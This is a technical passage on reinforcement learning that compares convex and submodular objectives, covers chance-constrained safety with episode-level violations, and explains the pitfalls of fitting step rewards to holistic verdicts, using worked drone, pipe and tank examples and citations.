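A drone inspecting a building should photograph all of it, since twenty photographs of the same wall are worth little more than one. A fixed reward per photograph can't express this, because a photograph's value depends on what else the drone has photographed. Researchers handle such goals with two approaches that are easy to confuse. Convex reinforcement learning scores how a policy divides its time among states, averaged over many episodes. Submodular reinforcement learning scores the set of things an agent visits in a single episode, and a visit adds less if the agent has already seen something similar.

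### Scoring how a policy divides its time

A policy's occupancy, d, is the share of time it spends in each state and action, averaged over episodes. With ordinary step rewards, the policy's average reward per step is

Σ r(s, a) · d(s, a),

which is a weighted sum of the occupancy with fixed weights. Convex reinforcement learning replaces this sum with a curved function F(d). Common choices are:

- entropy, −Σ d(s) log d(s), which is highest if the agent spends equal time in every state;
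- closeness to a demonstrator whose occupancy is d_E, measured by −Σ (d(s, a) − d_E(s, a))²;
- balance, such as the smaller of the shares of time spent in two wings of a building.

All three objectives are concave, so a mixture of two occupancies scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their separate scores. The name "convex" comes from the equivalent problem of minimizing −F, which is convex. Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* that this curvature invalidates the usual Bellman equations.

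Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, get around this by solving a sequence of ordinary problems. Their algorithm keeps a mixture of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the occupancy of the current mixture.
2. Set the reward for each state to the gradient of F, which is the rate at which F would rise if the agent spent slightly more time there.
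3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for these rewards.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and scale down the others.

For entropy, the gradient is −log d(s) − 1, so the reward is highest in the states the agent visits least. Suppose the drone spends 80% of its time in the west wing and 20% in the east. Leaving out the −1, which is the same for both wings, a step in the west earns 0.22 and a step in the east earns 1.61. The best policy for these rewards goes east and stays there. Adding that policy to the mixture with a weight of 10% lowers the west's share to 72%. Further rounds lower it to 65%, 58%, 52% and 47%. The reward is then higher in the west, so the next policy goes there.

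Each round removes a fraction η of the remaining shortfall, apart from a small error. For smooth functions, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best score is of order (β/ε) · log(B/ε), where B limits the size of the gradient and β limits how fast it changes. This doesn't depend directly on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth, because its gradient becomes infinite for a state the agent never visits. Hazan and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version, and their bound for it grows with the number of states.

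*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes the same procedure as a game. One player sets a cost for each state and action, and the other looks for a policy with a low total cost. If the cost player always chooses the best costs in hindsight, these costs are the gradient of −F at the average occupancy so far, and the game can reproduce Hazan and colleagues' algorithm. With suitable players, the score of the average occupancy after K rounds is within order 1/√K of the best. When the goal is to imitate a demonstrator, the reward is proportional to d_E − d, so the agent earns positive reward wherever the demonstrator spends more time than it does.

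The reward has to keep changing because, as Zahavy and colleagues prove, no single fixed reward has the same best policies as F in general. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that never acts at random, but reaching the highest entropy may require randomness. In the drone example, both wings earn the same reward once the drone has balanced its time between them. Under that final reward, staying in the west forever is as good as any other policy, so the reward alone wouldn't teach a new agent to balance its time.

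Memory does not help. For any history-dependent policy with occupancy d, the memoryless policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/d(s) has the same occupancy, and therefore the same F.

### When the judge sees one episode at a time

An agent that follows Hazan and colleagues' mixture draws one policy at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. In the drone example, the drone would spend about half of its episodes entirely in the west wing and the rest entirely in the east wing. Occupancy is balanced on average across episodes, but an owner who orders one inspection gets photographs of only half the building.

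Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the order of averaging and scoring. If d_τ is the share of time spent in each state during one episode, convex reinforcement learning maximizes

F(average of d_τ),

while a judge who scores every episode separately cares about

the average of F(d_τ).

These are equal if F is a weighted sum. If F is concave, as entropy is, the average of the scores can't exceed the score of the average. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, which is right for a convex F.)

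*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) considers an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough time to see everything once. Suppose each room has ten places, an episode has 20 steps, and walking between the rooms takes no time.

| Policy | Share of time in each room, over many episodes | Entropy of the average occupancy | Average entropy of a single episode | Places seen in an episode |
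|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a room by coin toss and tour it twice | 50% | 4.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 10 |
| Toss a coin before each tour | 50% | 4.32 bits | 3.82 bits | 10 or 20, with equal probability |
| Tour one room, then the other | 50% | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits | 20 |

All three policies spend 5% of their time in each place on average, so convex reinforcement learning can't distinguish them. A judge who sees one episode would rank them in the order of the table, from worst to best. (The paper gives equal probabilities to touring the left room twice, the right room twice and each room once. With a fair coin before each tour, they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.)

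In this building, an agent that knows the step number can see both rooms without any other memory if it goes left in the first half of the episode and right in the second. This plan fails if chance decides which room the agent enters first. When it returns to the middle, it then has to remember which room it has already seen. Without that memory, it sees both rooms only half the time.

The three researchers prove that some deterministic, history-dependent policy is always optimal for single-episode entropy. A memoryless policy is suboptimal wherever it has to randomize to make up for what it can't remember. In a nine-step task with three states, a small version of the two rooms, the agent with memory followed an ideal route in every episode, while a memoryless agent often didn't. Remembering the previous state was enough there. In another small task, where one state was hard to reach, an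 agent that remembered less than the full history achieved lower entropy. The researchers also prove that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard in general.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern for other goals. In a 12-step imitation task, the demonstrator spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. A policy planned for single episodes matched these shares every time, while the policy with the best average occupancy missed them in some episodes. The pattern also held in a small investment task, where only an agent with memory could adjust its risk-taking to what had already happened.

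The paper also bounds the loss from planning for the average when the judge pools n episodes before scoring them. The loss is at most of order

LT√(S/n),

where T is the episode length, S the number of states and L a measure of how sharply F responds to changes in the occupancy. The bound is very loose. With 20 states, 20 steps and L = 1, no loss can exceed 2, but at 95% confidence the bound stays above 2 until the judge pools about 470,000 episodes. The small experiments are therefore better evidence about ordinary cases than the theorem is.

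Planning for the average is right if the judge pools many episodes. An owner who sends the drone out 100 times and keeps all the photographs loses little from the coin toss, because the west wing's share of the time will usually be within 10 percentage points of half. But if the judge evaluates each episode separately, the policy needs to be planned for single episodes.

### Planning for a single episode

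For a single episode, the agent can keep a record of its visits so far and receive F at the end. If episodes have a fixed length and no discounting, the record only needs to count the visits to each state. With three states and 20 visits, there are 231 possible combinations of final counts, compared with about 3.5 billion sequences. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of states.

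*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) studies endless episodes in which later steps count for less. The agent's record is a running occupancy that weights each visit by its discount. The paper proves that planning is NP-hard even if −F is smooth and convex. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up exactly to a target. The agent decides whether to include each number, and its penalty is the squared distance between the sum and the target, so it can avoid any penalty exactly when the problem has a solution.

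At each step, their algorithm simulates possible futures from the current state and record, concentrating on the promising ones, and then picks an action. This avoids planning for every possible record. They compared it with the policy that is best for the average occupancy in nine settings, covering exploration, imitation and protection against the worst of several cost functions. With 4,000 simulations per step, the algorithm did better in eight and tied in one. The average cost fell from 0.05 to 0.02 for imitation on a small grid, and from 0.70 to 0.61 for exploration in a task with a car on a hill. The method needs a simulator of the environment, and its record becomes unwieldy if there are many states and actions.

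Other recent work keeps the average objective. Moreno and colleagues give an algorithm with near-optimal regret when the agent doesn't know the environment's dynamics. In a harder case, where the agent sees only the value of F for its policy's occupancy, their regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This resembles learning from verdicts, but each number describes a policy's average behavior rather than a particular episode. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses a structured model of the dynamics, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers utilities that depend on a further parameter. The policies in both papers have no memory of earlier states. Such policies are sufficient for an average objective but, as the two rooms show, may not be for a single episode.

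### Scoring what one episode covers

Submodular reinforcement learning starts from the single episode. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for goals such as mapping an area, where an observation is worth less if the agent has made similar ones. Let F(A) be the score for visiting the set of places A. F is submodular if

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

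whenever B contains everything in A, and v is a place outside B. In words, a new place adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that includes it. The amount it adds is its marginal gain.

Suppose a drone inspects a pipe with eight sections from three stops, and its score is the number of different sections it sees.

| Stop | Sections in view | Gain as the first stop | Gain after the north stop | Gain after both other stops |
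|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 to 4 | 4 | 0 (a repeat visit) | 2 |
| Middle | 3 to 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| South | 6 to 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The middle stop is worth 4, 2 or 1, depending on what the drone has already seen. The two-step interaction test gives 6 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −2 for the north and middle stops. A verdict is submodular if no such interaction is positive, whatever else the agent has visited. The all-success verdict is not submodular, because its final correct step adds the most.

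If each stop had a fixed reward equal to the number of sections the drone would see by going there first, the drone would learn to hover at the north stop instead of visiting both stops. Two steps at the north stop would earn 8 points for seeing four sections, while visiting north and then south would earn only 7 points for seeing seven sections.

Coverage also differs from balance within an episode. One agent might spend 11 of its 20 steps in one place and one step in each of nine others, while another spends two steps in each of ten places. A judge who counts places would score them equally, because both visit ten. However, the first agent's single-episode entropy is only 2.4 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the second.

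To turn coverage into step rewards, the agent could remember which places it has visited and earn the marginal gain of each new one. But the state must then include the set of visited places, and n places have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty places have about a million subsets, or about 20 million states once the agent's position is included. Prajapat and colleagues' grid experiments use 900 cells, which have more than 10²⁷⁰ subsets, although a 40-step episode can produce only a tiny fraction of them.

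### Why travel makes coverage hard

If the drone could jump to any stop at any time, a greedy rule that always picks the stop with the highest marginal gain would work well. For a limited number of stops and a submodular score that never falls when a place is added, a classical theorem guarantees that greedy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. With two visits to the pipe, greedy might break the opening tie in favor of the middle stop and end with six sections. The drone would see seven from the best pair, north and south, so greedy would achieve about 86% of the best score.

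This guarantee fails when the drone has to travel, because a greedy drone may use up its time on a nearby attraction that leads nowhere else. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best score in every environment, even if nothing happens by chance. Their proof uses the submodular orienteering problem, in which the goal is to find a walk of limited length through a network that maximizes a submodular score of the points visited. Each step along the network becomes an action, so a good algorithm for the agent would also be a good algorithm for finding the walk. This is a worst-case result, and many practical environments may be easier.

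The paper's own algorithm, SubPO, trains a policy using marginal gains. After each batch of episodes, it makes an action more likely if the gains that followed it were high compared with a baseline. Like the rewards for changes in a running maximum, these gains add up to the episode's total score. On the route north, south, middle, they are 4, 3 and 1, for a total of eight sections seen. The gains give much less noisy guidance than a single total, but calculating them requires a score for unfinished episodes, which a program that counts pipe sections can provide but an overseer who gives only a final verdict does not.

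SubPO has two guarantees. The first applies to environments where each action takes the agent almost directly to a chosen place, wherever it was before. Training with a suitable update rule can then reach 63% of the best score. The second applies to any environment and guarantees at least a fraction 1 − c of the best score, where the curvature, c, measures how much of a place's value other visits can remove. If the drone visits each pipe stop at most once, the worst case is the middle stop, whose gain can fall from 4 to 1. The curvature is then 0.75, so the policy is guaranteed at least 25% of the best score.

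This second guarantee falls to zero when a repeat visit adds nothing, because Prajapat and colleagues count visits to the same place at different steps as separate items, which makes c equal to 1. This happens in coverage tasks where the agent can stay put. Their argument also gives the same fraction for an agent that maximizes fixed rewards, so it can't explain why SubPO does better.

Prajapat and colleagues compared SubPO with an agent whose reward for visiting a place stayed the same on every visit. In a simulation based on gorilla nests in a sanctuary in Cameroon, a drone with fixed rewards got stuck over an area with many nests, while one trained with SubPO covered several areas. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand still with fixed rewards and to explore with SubPO. In a car-racing task with 13 turns, a car trained with SubPO learned to drive around the track by trying to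 see as much of it as possible, although the researchers acknowledge that other step rewards could also have taught it to drive.

Whether memory helped the policy depended on the task. In the gorilla task, a memoryless policy did as well as one that saw the full history, and it learned from fewer episodes. But in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, the memoryless policy explored mainly one side, while the policy with memory learned to explore the other room too. A policy that used only the position and step number could have covered both rooms, but training didn't produce one. Memory can therefore make a good route easier to learn even when it isn't necessary.

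### Later work on coverage

*Global Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to verdicts with increasing returns, such as the all-success verdict, and to mixtures of increasing and diminishing returns. According to the survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), the method solves a sequence of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems, and its guarantees depend on curvature. This resembles Hazan and colleagues' use of gradients, but the score applies to the episode itself instead of the average occupancy. In *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025), Anand, Banerjee and Ali propose another approximate method and report higher rewards than their baselines. Prajapat and colleagues' hardness result still applies, so no fast method of this kind can guarantee a constant fraction of the best score on every problem.

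Diminishing returns can also arise within a team, since two drones that photograph the same wall add little to each other's work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives a greedy method that reaches at least half the best possible team score when the dynamics are known. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of agents, whereas planning all their actions jointly takes exponential time. If the agents have to learn the dynamics, their regret, measured against half the best score, grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

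*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) considers teams whose score has diminishing returns over the whole episode and whose earlier moves limit where they can go later. It points out that overlap between agents at the same step can reduce the 1 − c guarantee to zero, even if the team's score is a sum of step rewards.

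## What if one safety violation fails the whole episode?

An overseer who fails an episode for any safety violation counts only the first one. Later violations don't change the verdict, just as a second photograph of the same wall adds nothing to a drone's coverage. Such an overseer can set a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode contains any violation:

P(at least one violation) ≤ δ.

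The agent then earns as much reward as it can within this limit. The earlier rule that a policy may open the password file in at most 10% of episodes is a chance constraint with δ = 0.1.

Most research on safe reinforcement learning instead gives each step a cost and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay below a threshold. If every violation costs 1, the total is K, the number of violations. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can meet such a limit and still break the safety rule in every episode. The table shows how far the two measures can differ when episodes have 100 steps.

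| Pattern of violations | Expected violations per episode | Episodes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one violation in every episode | 1 | 100% |
| All 100 steps in violation, in 1% of episodes | 1 | 1% |
| A 0.1% risk at each step, independently | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 20 steps in violation, in 0.5% of episodes | 0.1 | 0.5% |

In the third row, all 100 steps are safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%. An exact formula connects the two measures:

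E[K] = P(K ≥ 1) × (average number of violations in a failing episode).

It also gives the union bound. A failing episode contains at least one violation, so the average in the formula is at least 1, and

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[K] = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_H,

where p_h is the probability of a violation at step h. The steps don't have to be independent. The bound overstates the failure probability by exactly the average number of violations in a failing episode, which is 1.05 in the third row and 20 in the fourth. It is therefore nearly exact when violations are rare and isolated. It is too cautious when they come in runs, as when a car that leaves its lane takes several seconds to return. In very long episodes it can say nothing at all. With an independent risk of 0.1% at each of 2,000 steps, the sum is 2, while the failure probability is 86%.

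*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this bound to turn a chance constraint into a limit that standard algorithms can handle. The probability of being in a safe state, averaged over the H steps, must be at least 1 − δ/H. For δ = 10% and 100 steps, that is 99.9%, or at most 0.1 expected violations per episode. Any policy that meets this limit fails in at most 10% of episodes. But if its violations come in runs of 20, it fails in at most 0.5%, and the agent may have given up reward for more safety than the overseer asked for.

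Their theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists if some policy fails in at most δ/H of episodes, which is 0.1% here. The condition is this strict because it covers the worst case, in which every failing episode is unsafe at all 100 steps.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain show that if the agent can represent any policy, the extra caution reduces the reward by at most λδ(H − 1)/H, where λ measures how quickly the best reward would rise if the overseer relaxed the cautious limit. The loss is small if safety is easy to achieve, because λ is then small.

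### Paying only for the first violation

The agent needs no bound if it can see each violation as it occurs. It adds a "failed" flag to its state (a reward machine with two states) and, as with the running minimum, sets each step's cost to the change in the flag. An episode with violations at steps 30, 31 and 70 then has a cost of 1 at step 30 and 0 everywhere else. The expected total cost is therefore exactly the failure probability, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on expected cost.

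The agent can now set a penalty λ for failure and use the Bellman recursion to maximize its reward minus λ times the safety cost. Choosing the right penalty can be awkward. Suppose a careful policy earns 8 points and fails in 2% of episodes, while a quick one earns 10 points and fails in 20%. The quick policy is better if the penalty is below 11.1 points, and the careful one is better above that. If at most 10% of episodes may fail, the agent does best by randomizing, as it did to meet a required success rate. It chooses the quick policy in 44% of episodes and earns 8.9 points on average. An overseer might dislike this, because every episode under the quick policy still has a 20% risk of failure.

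Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, treat violations as error states that end the episode, so their agent doesn't need a flag. It learns two tables, one for reward and one for the risk of reaching an error state, and maximizes

ξ × (expected reward) − (risk).

The weight ξ starts at 0, which gives the safest policy the agent can find, and rises until the risk would exceed the limit. This search covers only policies that never randomize, so in the example above it would return the careful one. Geibel and Wysotzki call the method a heuristic and say it gives no performance guarantee in advance, although the user can measure the risk of the finished policy.

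The method was tested on a tank that feeds a chemical plant. The outflow should stay close to a target for 16 steps, while the tank's level has to stay within set bounds with a given probability. The table compares the method with an earlier analytical one by the squared deviation from the target, where lower is better.

| Method | Level within bounds in at least 80% of episodes | In at least 90% |
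|---|---|---|
| Analytical method, with a fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned policy that sees the tank's level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned schedule beat the analytical one at 80% and lost to it at 90%, so the clear improvement in the last row probably comes from observing the tank's level. The experiment also shows that a policy can avoid variable rewards and still commit violations. A policy that always sets the outflow to its target always has zero deviation, so a method that penalizes variance doesn't penalize it, however often the tank leaves its bounds.

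When the dynamics are known, planners can use dynamic programming. Ono, Pavone and colleagues applied a chance-constrained version to robotic space exploration. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) handles a constraint on the whole mission by adding a space of functions to the ordinary state. It characterizes the optimal solutions and is meant as a basis for approximate methods.

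### A budget that runs out

Some overseers tolerate a little unsafe behavior and fail the episode only when the total exceeds a budget. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state. If each violation costs 1 and the budget is 0, the remaining budget records whether the episode has failed, just as the failed flag does.

Their goal is stricter than a chance constraint, because the agent should stay within the budget with probability 1. In theory, the agent receives an infinite penalty once it has exceeded the budget, so any policy with a finite expected penalty is safe. If chance can cause a violation under every policy, the expected penalty is always infinite and can't be used to compare policies. In practice, the agent receives a large finite penalty n at every step after exceeding the budget. A late violation therefore adds a smaller total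 penalty than an early one, and the safety guarantee becomes approximate.

Sootla and colleagues added the budget to several standard algorithms. In a pendulum swing-up task, the three model-free algorithms they adapted kept every test episode within the budget, while methods that limit the average cost exceeded it in some episodes. Such results can't rule out rare failures, and in a harder navigation task a few episodes did exceed the budget.

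Limiting the average can be unsafe even without randomness in the environment. In a double pendulum experiment, agents with this kind of limit stayed well within the budget from some starting positions and exceeded it from others, so the average looked acceptable. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state, the agent became too cautious and left part of the budget unused. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unsafe episodes, but some returned at 10,000 or more, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

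### Learning from the failure rate itself

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain avoid both the union bound and the flag by estimating how a change in the policy would affect the failure probability. Their simplest method makes every action in a safe episode more likely. After a failed episode, it makes no safety update, so the agent learns only from its rewards. This doesn't require knowing where the violation occurred, but the agent learns very little about safety if nearly every episode fails.

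A second version also learns to predict the chance of staying safe until the end. If the first violation comes at step 80, the agent can still learn from the actions before it. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain prove that the weights on the actions vary less from episode to episode in this version, though they acknowledge that this doesn't quite prove that the updates themselves vary less.

The penalty for a failed episode changes during training. With δ = 10%, each failed episode raises the penalty nine times as much as a safe one lowers it, so the penalty holds steady when one episode in ten fails. In the long run, the failure probability averaged over training is at most δ, and the average reward is close to the best that the constraint allows. This guarantee assumes that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy for each penalty before the penalty changes, but in the experiments the agent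 updates its policy only once between changes. The guarantee also covers only the average over training, so the final policy could still fail too often.

### When the overseer doesn't say where the violation was

Tracking the failed flag and the remaining budget requires seeing violations as they occur, and an overseer who labels individual steps can report them. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, study an agent that is told whether each action was safe and must, at every step, keep all its remaining actions safe with high probability. Checking one action at a time isn't enough, because a car traveling at 100 km/h one meter from a wall has no safe action left, even if every earlier action was safe when judged alone.

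Their agent predicts safety with a logistic model and stays close to a cautious policy, such as driving slowly, when it has little safety margin. In 100 random grid worlds with 50 steps per episode, it took no unsafe actions, compared with an average of 3.3 for an agent that checked only the current action. It earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety, while the agent that checked only the current action earned 86%. (The formula printed for the guarantee multiplies the chances of unsafe actions where it should multiply those of safe ones, which seems to be a misprint.)

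Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, limit how many such labels the agent requests. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent never acts unsafely during training. Wachi and colleagues object that the proof assumes a known safe action in every state, which the car in front of the wall doesn't have.

Unsafe steps are harder to identify if the overseer reports only that the episode was unsafe. Suppose each action in each state is either safe or unsafe, whatever came before. A safe label then means that every step was safe, but an unsafe label means only that at least one step was unsafe.

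*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) covers labels for whole episodes or for segments of them. The obvious model multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe and fits the product to the labels. In a long episode, this product is almost zero at the start of training, which makes training unstable. For example, if each of 1,000 steps has an estimated 50% chance of being safe, the product is about 10⁻³⁰¹.

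Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its episode and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step is

(appearances in safe episodes) / (all appearances),

and the agent treats the step as unsafe if this is below one half. If the labels are correct, a truly unsafe step never appears in a safe episode, so the classifier catches every unsafe step that the data cover. Its mistakes all go the other way. Suppose the agent opens the same editor at the start of every episode, and 60% of the recorded episodes are unsafe. The classifier then marks opening the editor as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expect more data to reduce such mistakes, but more episodes from the same policy would have the same proportions. The agent needs safer episodes or labels for shorter segments.

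The researchers ran into this problem in their driving simulator. The untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe, so they labeled single steps there and in tasks with small obstacles. In the other seven tasks, one label covered a whole episode. In one of these, a simulated cheetah earned about three quarters of the reward of the best agent that knew the true costs, and only 0.06% of its steps were violations. In a task that required a simple robot to stay within boundaries, 1.9% of steps were violations. Depending on how these steps were distributed, almost every episode could have contained a violation, or only about one in fifty. A program supplied all the labels, so the results don't show how well the method works when human labelers make mistakes.

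### Unknown costs and an unknown limit

A step's safety can also depend on earlier steps or on a running total. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that may leave its lane briefly to avoid a pothole. The overseer can tell whether a drive was acceptable, but may be unable to specify a cost for leaving the lane or a limit on the total cost.

Their model reads an episode step by step and estimates the probability that no violation has occurred yet. It uses a running summary of the history, so the same action can be harmless in one episode and serious in another. The estimate can only fall, because a later step can't undo a violation. Suppose it goes from 1 to 0.98, 0.97, 0.12 and 0.12. Each step multiplies the previous estimate by some factor, and the step's cost is minus the logarithm of that factor:

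| Step | Estimate after the step | Factor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The model blames the third step, although the overseer labeled only the episode.

These costs let the agent use standard methods that limit an expected total. Low and colleagues want at least 90% of episodes to be acceptable, so they limit the average total cost to −log 0.9, or 0.105. Under any policy within this limit, an episode's estimated probability of being acceptable averages at least 90%, but the limit can be much stricter than this target requires. An episode with an estimated 99% chance of containing a violation has a cost of 4.6. If all other episodes have zero cost, only 2.3% of episodes can be this bad, although the overseer would accept 10%. The model must also be accurate for the episodes that the current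 policy produces, so the researchers keep collecting new labels as the policy changes.

In the main experiments, a program labeled whole episodes or their opening parts as acceptable if the total cost was at most 25. The table summarizes eight tasks. RLSF is Chirra and colleagues' method, and the simple baseline uses a small neural network to estimate both the costs and the limit.

| Method | What the agent knows | Tasks with an average cost of at most 25 | Average number of labeled episodes per task |
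|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Costs and limit | 5 of 8 | None needed |
| CPPO-PID | Costs and limit | 7 of 8 | None needed |
| RLSF | Limit | 7 of 8 | 3,244 to 15,227 |
| Simple baseline | Neither | 3 of 8 | 6,000 or 12,000 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 8 of 8 | 2,749 to 5,830 |

TraCeS did well with little information, though it often earned less reward than the methods that knew the costs. But the results are average costs, and an average of 20 doesn't show how many episodes exceeded 25. A small human study came closer to testing the chance constraint. A person labeled 100 episodes per training run by whether a simulated cheetah fell within 150 steps, and agents trained with TraCeS avoided falling more often than those trained with RLSF or the baseline.

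The learned costs usually peaked near the step where the true total cost crossed the limit. This helps locate the failure, but the step that crosses the limit may be no worse than the 25 before it. Low and colleagues therefore describe their learned costs as useful for control and don't claim to recover the true costs.

An overseer who can judge the beginning of an episode can find the first violation. If the first 50 steps of an unsafe 100-step episode are acceptable, the first violation came later, and the overseer can next judge the first 75. Halving the remaining range each time finds the step in at most seven judgments.

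### After the first violation

Once an episode has failed, the agent has no reason to avoid further harm, just as it had no guidance once a target was out of reach. The methods above share this problem. Geibel and Wysotzki note that under a chance constraint, further violations "do not make things worse". An agent trained with Sauté RL receives the same penalty n at every step after it exceeds its safety budget, whatever it does.

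An agent that also earns reward for its task may behave less safely after its first violation. Suppose failing the episode loses the agent 11 points, and a shortcut earns 1 point but has a 20% chance of causing a violation. Before the first violation, the shortcut has an expected penalty of 2.2 points, so the agent avoids it. Afterwards, further violations carry no added penalty, so the agent takes every such shortcut. If the overseer allows failures in 10% of episodes, the agent may gain by concentrating its violations in those episodes and committing none in the rest.

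One remedy is to end the episode at the first violation. In a grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki tested, this also discourages violations, because the agent loses the chance to reach its goal. But it can have the opposite effect if the remaining steps would bring negative rewards. In the tank task, the reward is never above zero, and it is zero after a failure. An agent that has to move the outflow away from its target to keep the tank safe could avoid negative rewards by letting the level leave its bounds, and only the separate risk term discourages this.

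Ending the episode also requires someone to notice the violation in time, and stopping can be dangerous, such as when a car is on a motorway. Handing control to a cautious policy, such as one that drives slowly to the roadside, may be safer than stopping abruptly. If the episode ends at the violation, the agent gets no practice at recovering from it, which matters if nobody will stop the agent after training.

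The overseer can also use graded penalties, so that each further violation makes the outcome worse. The agent then has a reason to limit the damage, but it may accept more failed episodes if the failures are milder. Suppose policy A fails in 5% of episodes, with 20 violations each time, and policy B fails in 20%, with one violation each time. The penalty for the first violation in an episode is 10 points.

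| Cost of each further violation | Expected cost of policy A | Expected cost of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 2 points | 2.40 | 2.0 |

Doubling the penalty for later violations makes the agent prefer policy B, which fails four times as often. The overseer can prevent this by keeping the chance constraint as a separate limit and subtracting the graded penalties from the task reward. A 10% limit on the probability of failure then rules out policy B, whatever the penalty per violation.

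With graded costs, the overseer has to judge how bad a failure was as well as whether one occurred. Low and colleagues suggest severity levels for future work. A scale such as "safe", "minor" and "serious" would give an agent a reason to stop after a minor violation, but no reason to hold back once the episode counts as serious.

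## What goes wrong when step rewards are fitted to a holistic verdict?

TraCeS turns labels on whole episodes into a cost for each step. Many methods do the same with rewards. They collect finished episodes, look for step rewards whose totals come close to the verdicts, and train an agent on those rewards. This approach, called reward redistribution, is attractive because standard algorithms usually learn faster from a reward at every step than from one at the end. A good fit can recover the verdict if it is a sum of step rewards, but the procedure still produces step rewards when the verdict is holistic, and the mistake can't be detected from those rewards alone.

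### The best sum for "both steps succeed"

Suppose an episode has two steps, each of which succeeds (1) or fails (0), and passes only if both succeed, so the verdict is x₁x₂. In the recorded episodes, the first step succeeds with probability p and the second with probability q, independently. A designer looks for the constant c and weights w₁ and w₂ that minimize the average of

(x₁x₂ − c − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)².

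Multiplying out (x₁ − p)(x₂ − q) and rearranging gives

x₁x₂ = [q·x₁ + p·x₂ − pq] + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − q).

The last term averages zero. Because the steps are independent, it is also uncorrelated with x₁ and x₂, so no choice of constant and weights can reduce it. The best additive fit is therefore the part in square brackets.

The reward for a correct first step is q, how often the second step went well in the data. This reward depends on the policy that produced the episodes, so the same edit would earn a different reward if a better or worse agent had produced them.

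With p = q = 0.5, the fitted total is −0.25 if both steps fail, 0.25 if one succeeds, and 0.75 if both succeed. Suppose a program has two faulty modules. A patch always fixes the first and never the second. A rewrite fixes both with probability 0.4 and otherwise fixes neither.

| Policy | Average fitted total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.25 | 0% |
| Rewrite | 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 40% |

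An agent that maximizes the fitted rewards chooses the patch and never passes. More data wouldn't help, because no other sum of step rewards would fit the verdicts better.

As in the earlier comparison of two coin flips, the average of a sum depends only on how often each step succeeds, not on whether both succeed in the same episode. The fit therefore gives the same average total to the rewrite and to an agent that gets each step right 40% of the time, independently, and passes only 16% of episodes. This error matters when the agent has to trade success on one step for success on another. It does no harm if the agent can get both steps right every time, because both weights are positive and that policy has the highest fitted total.

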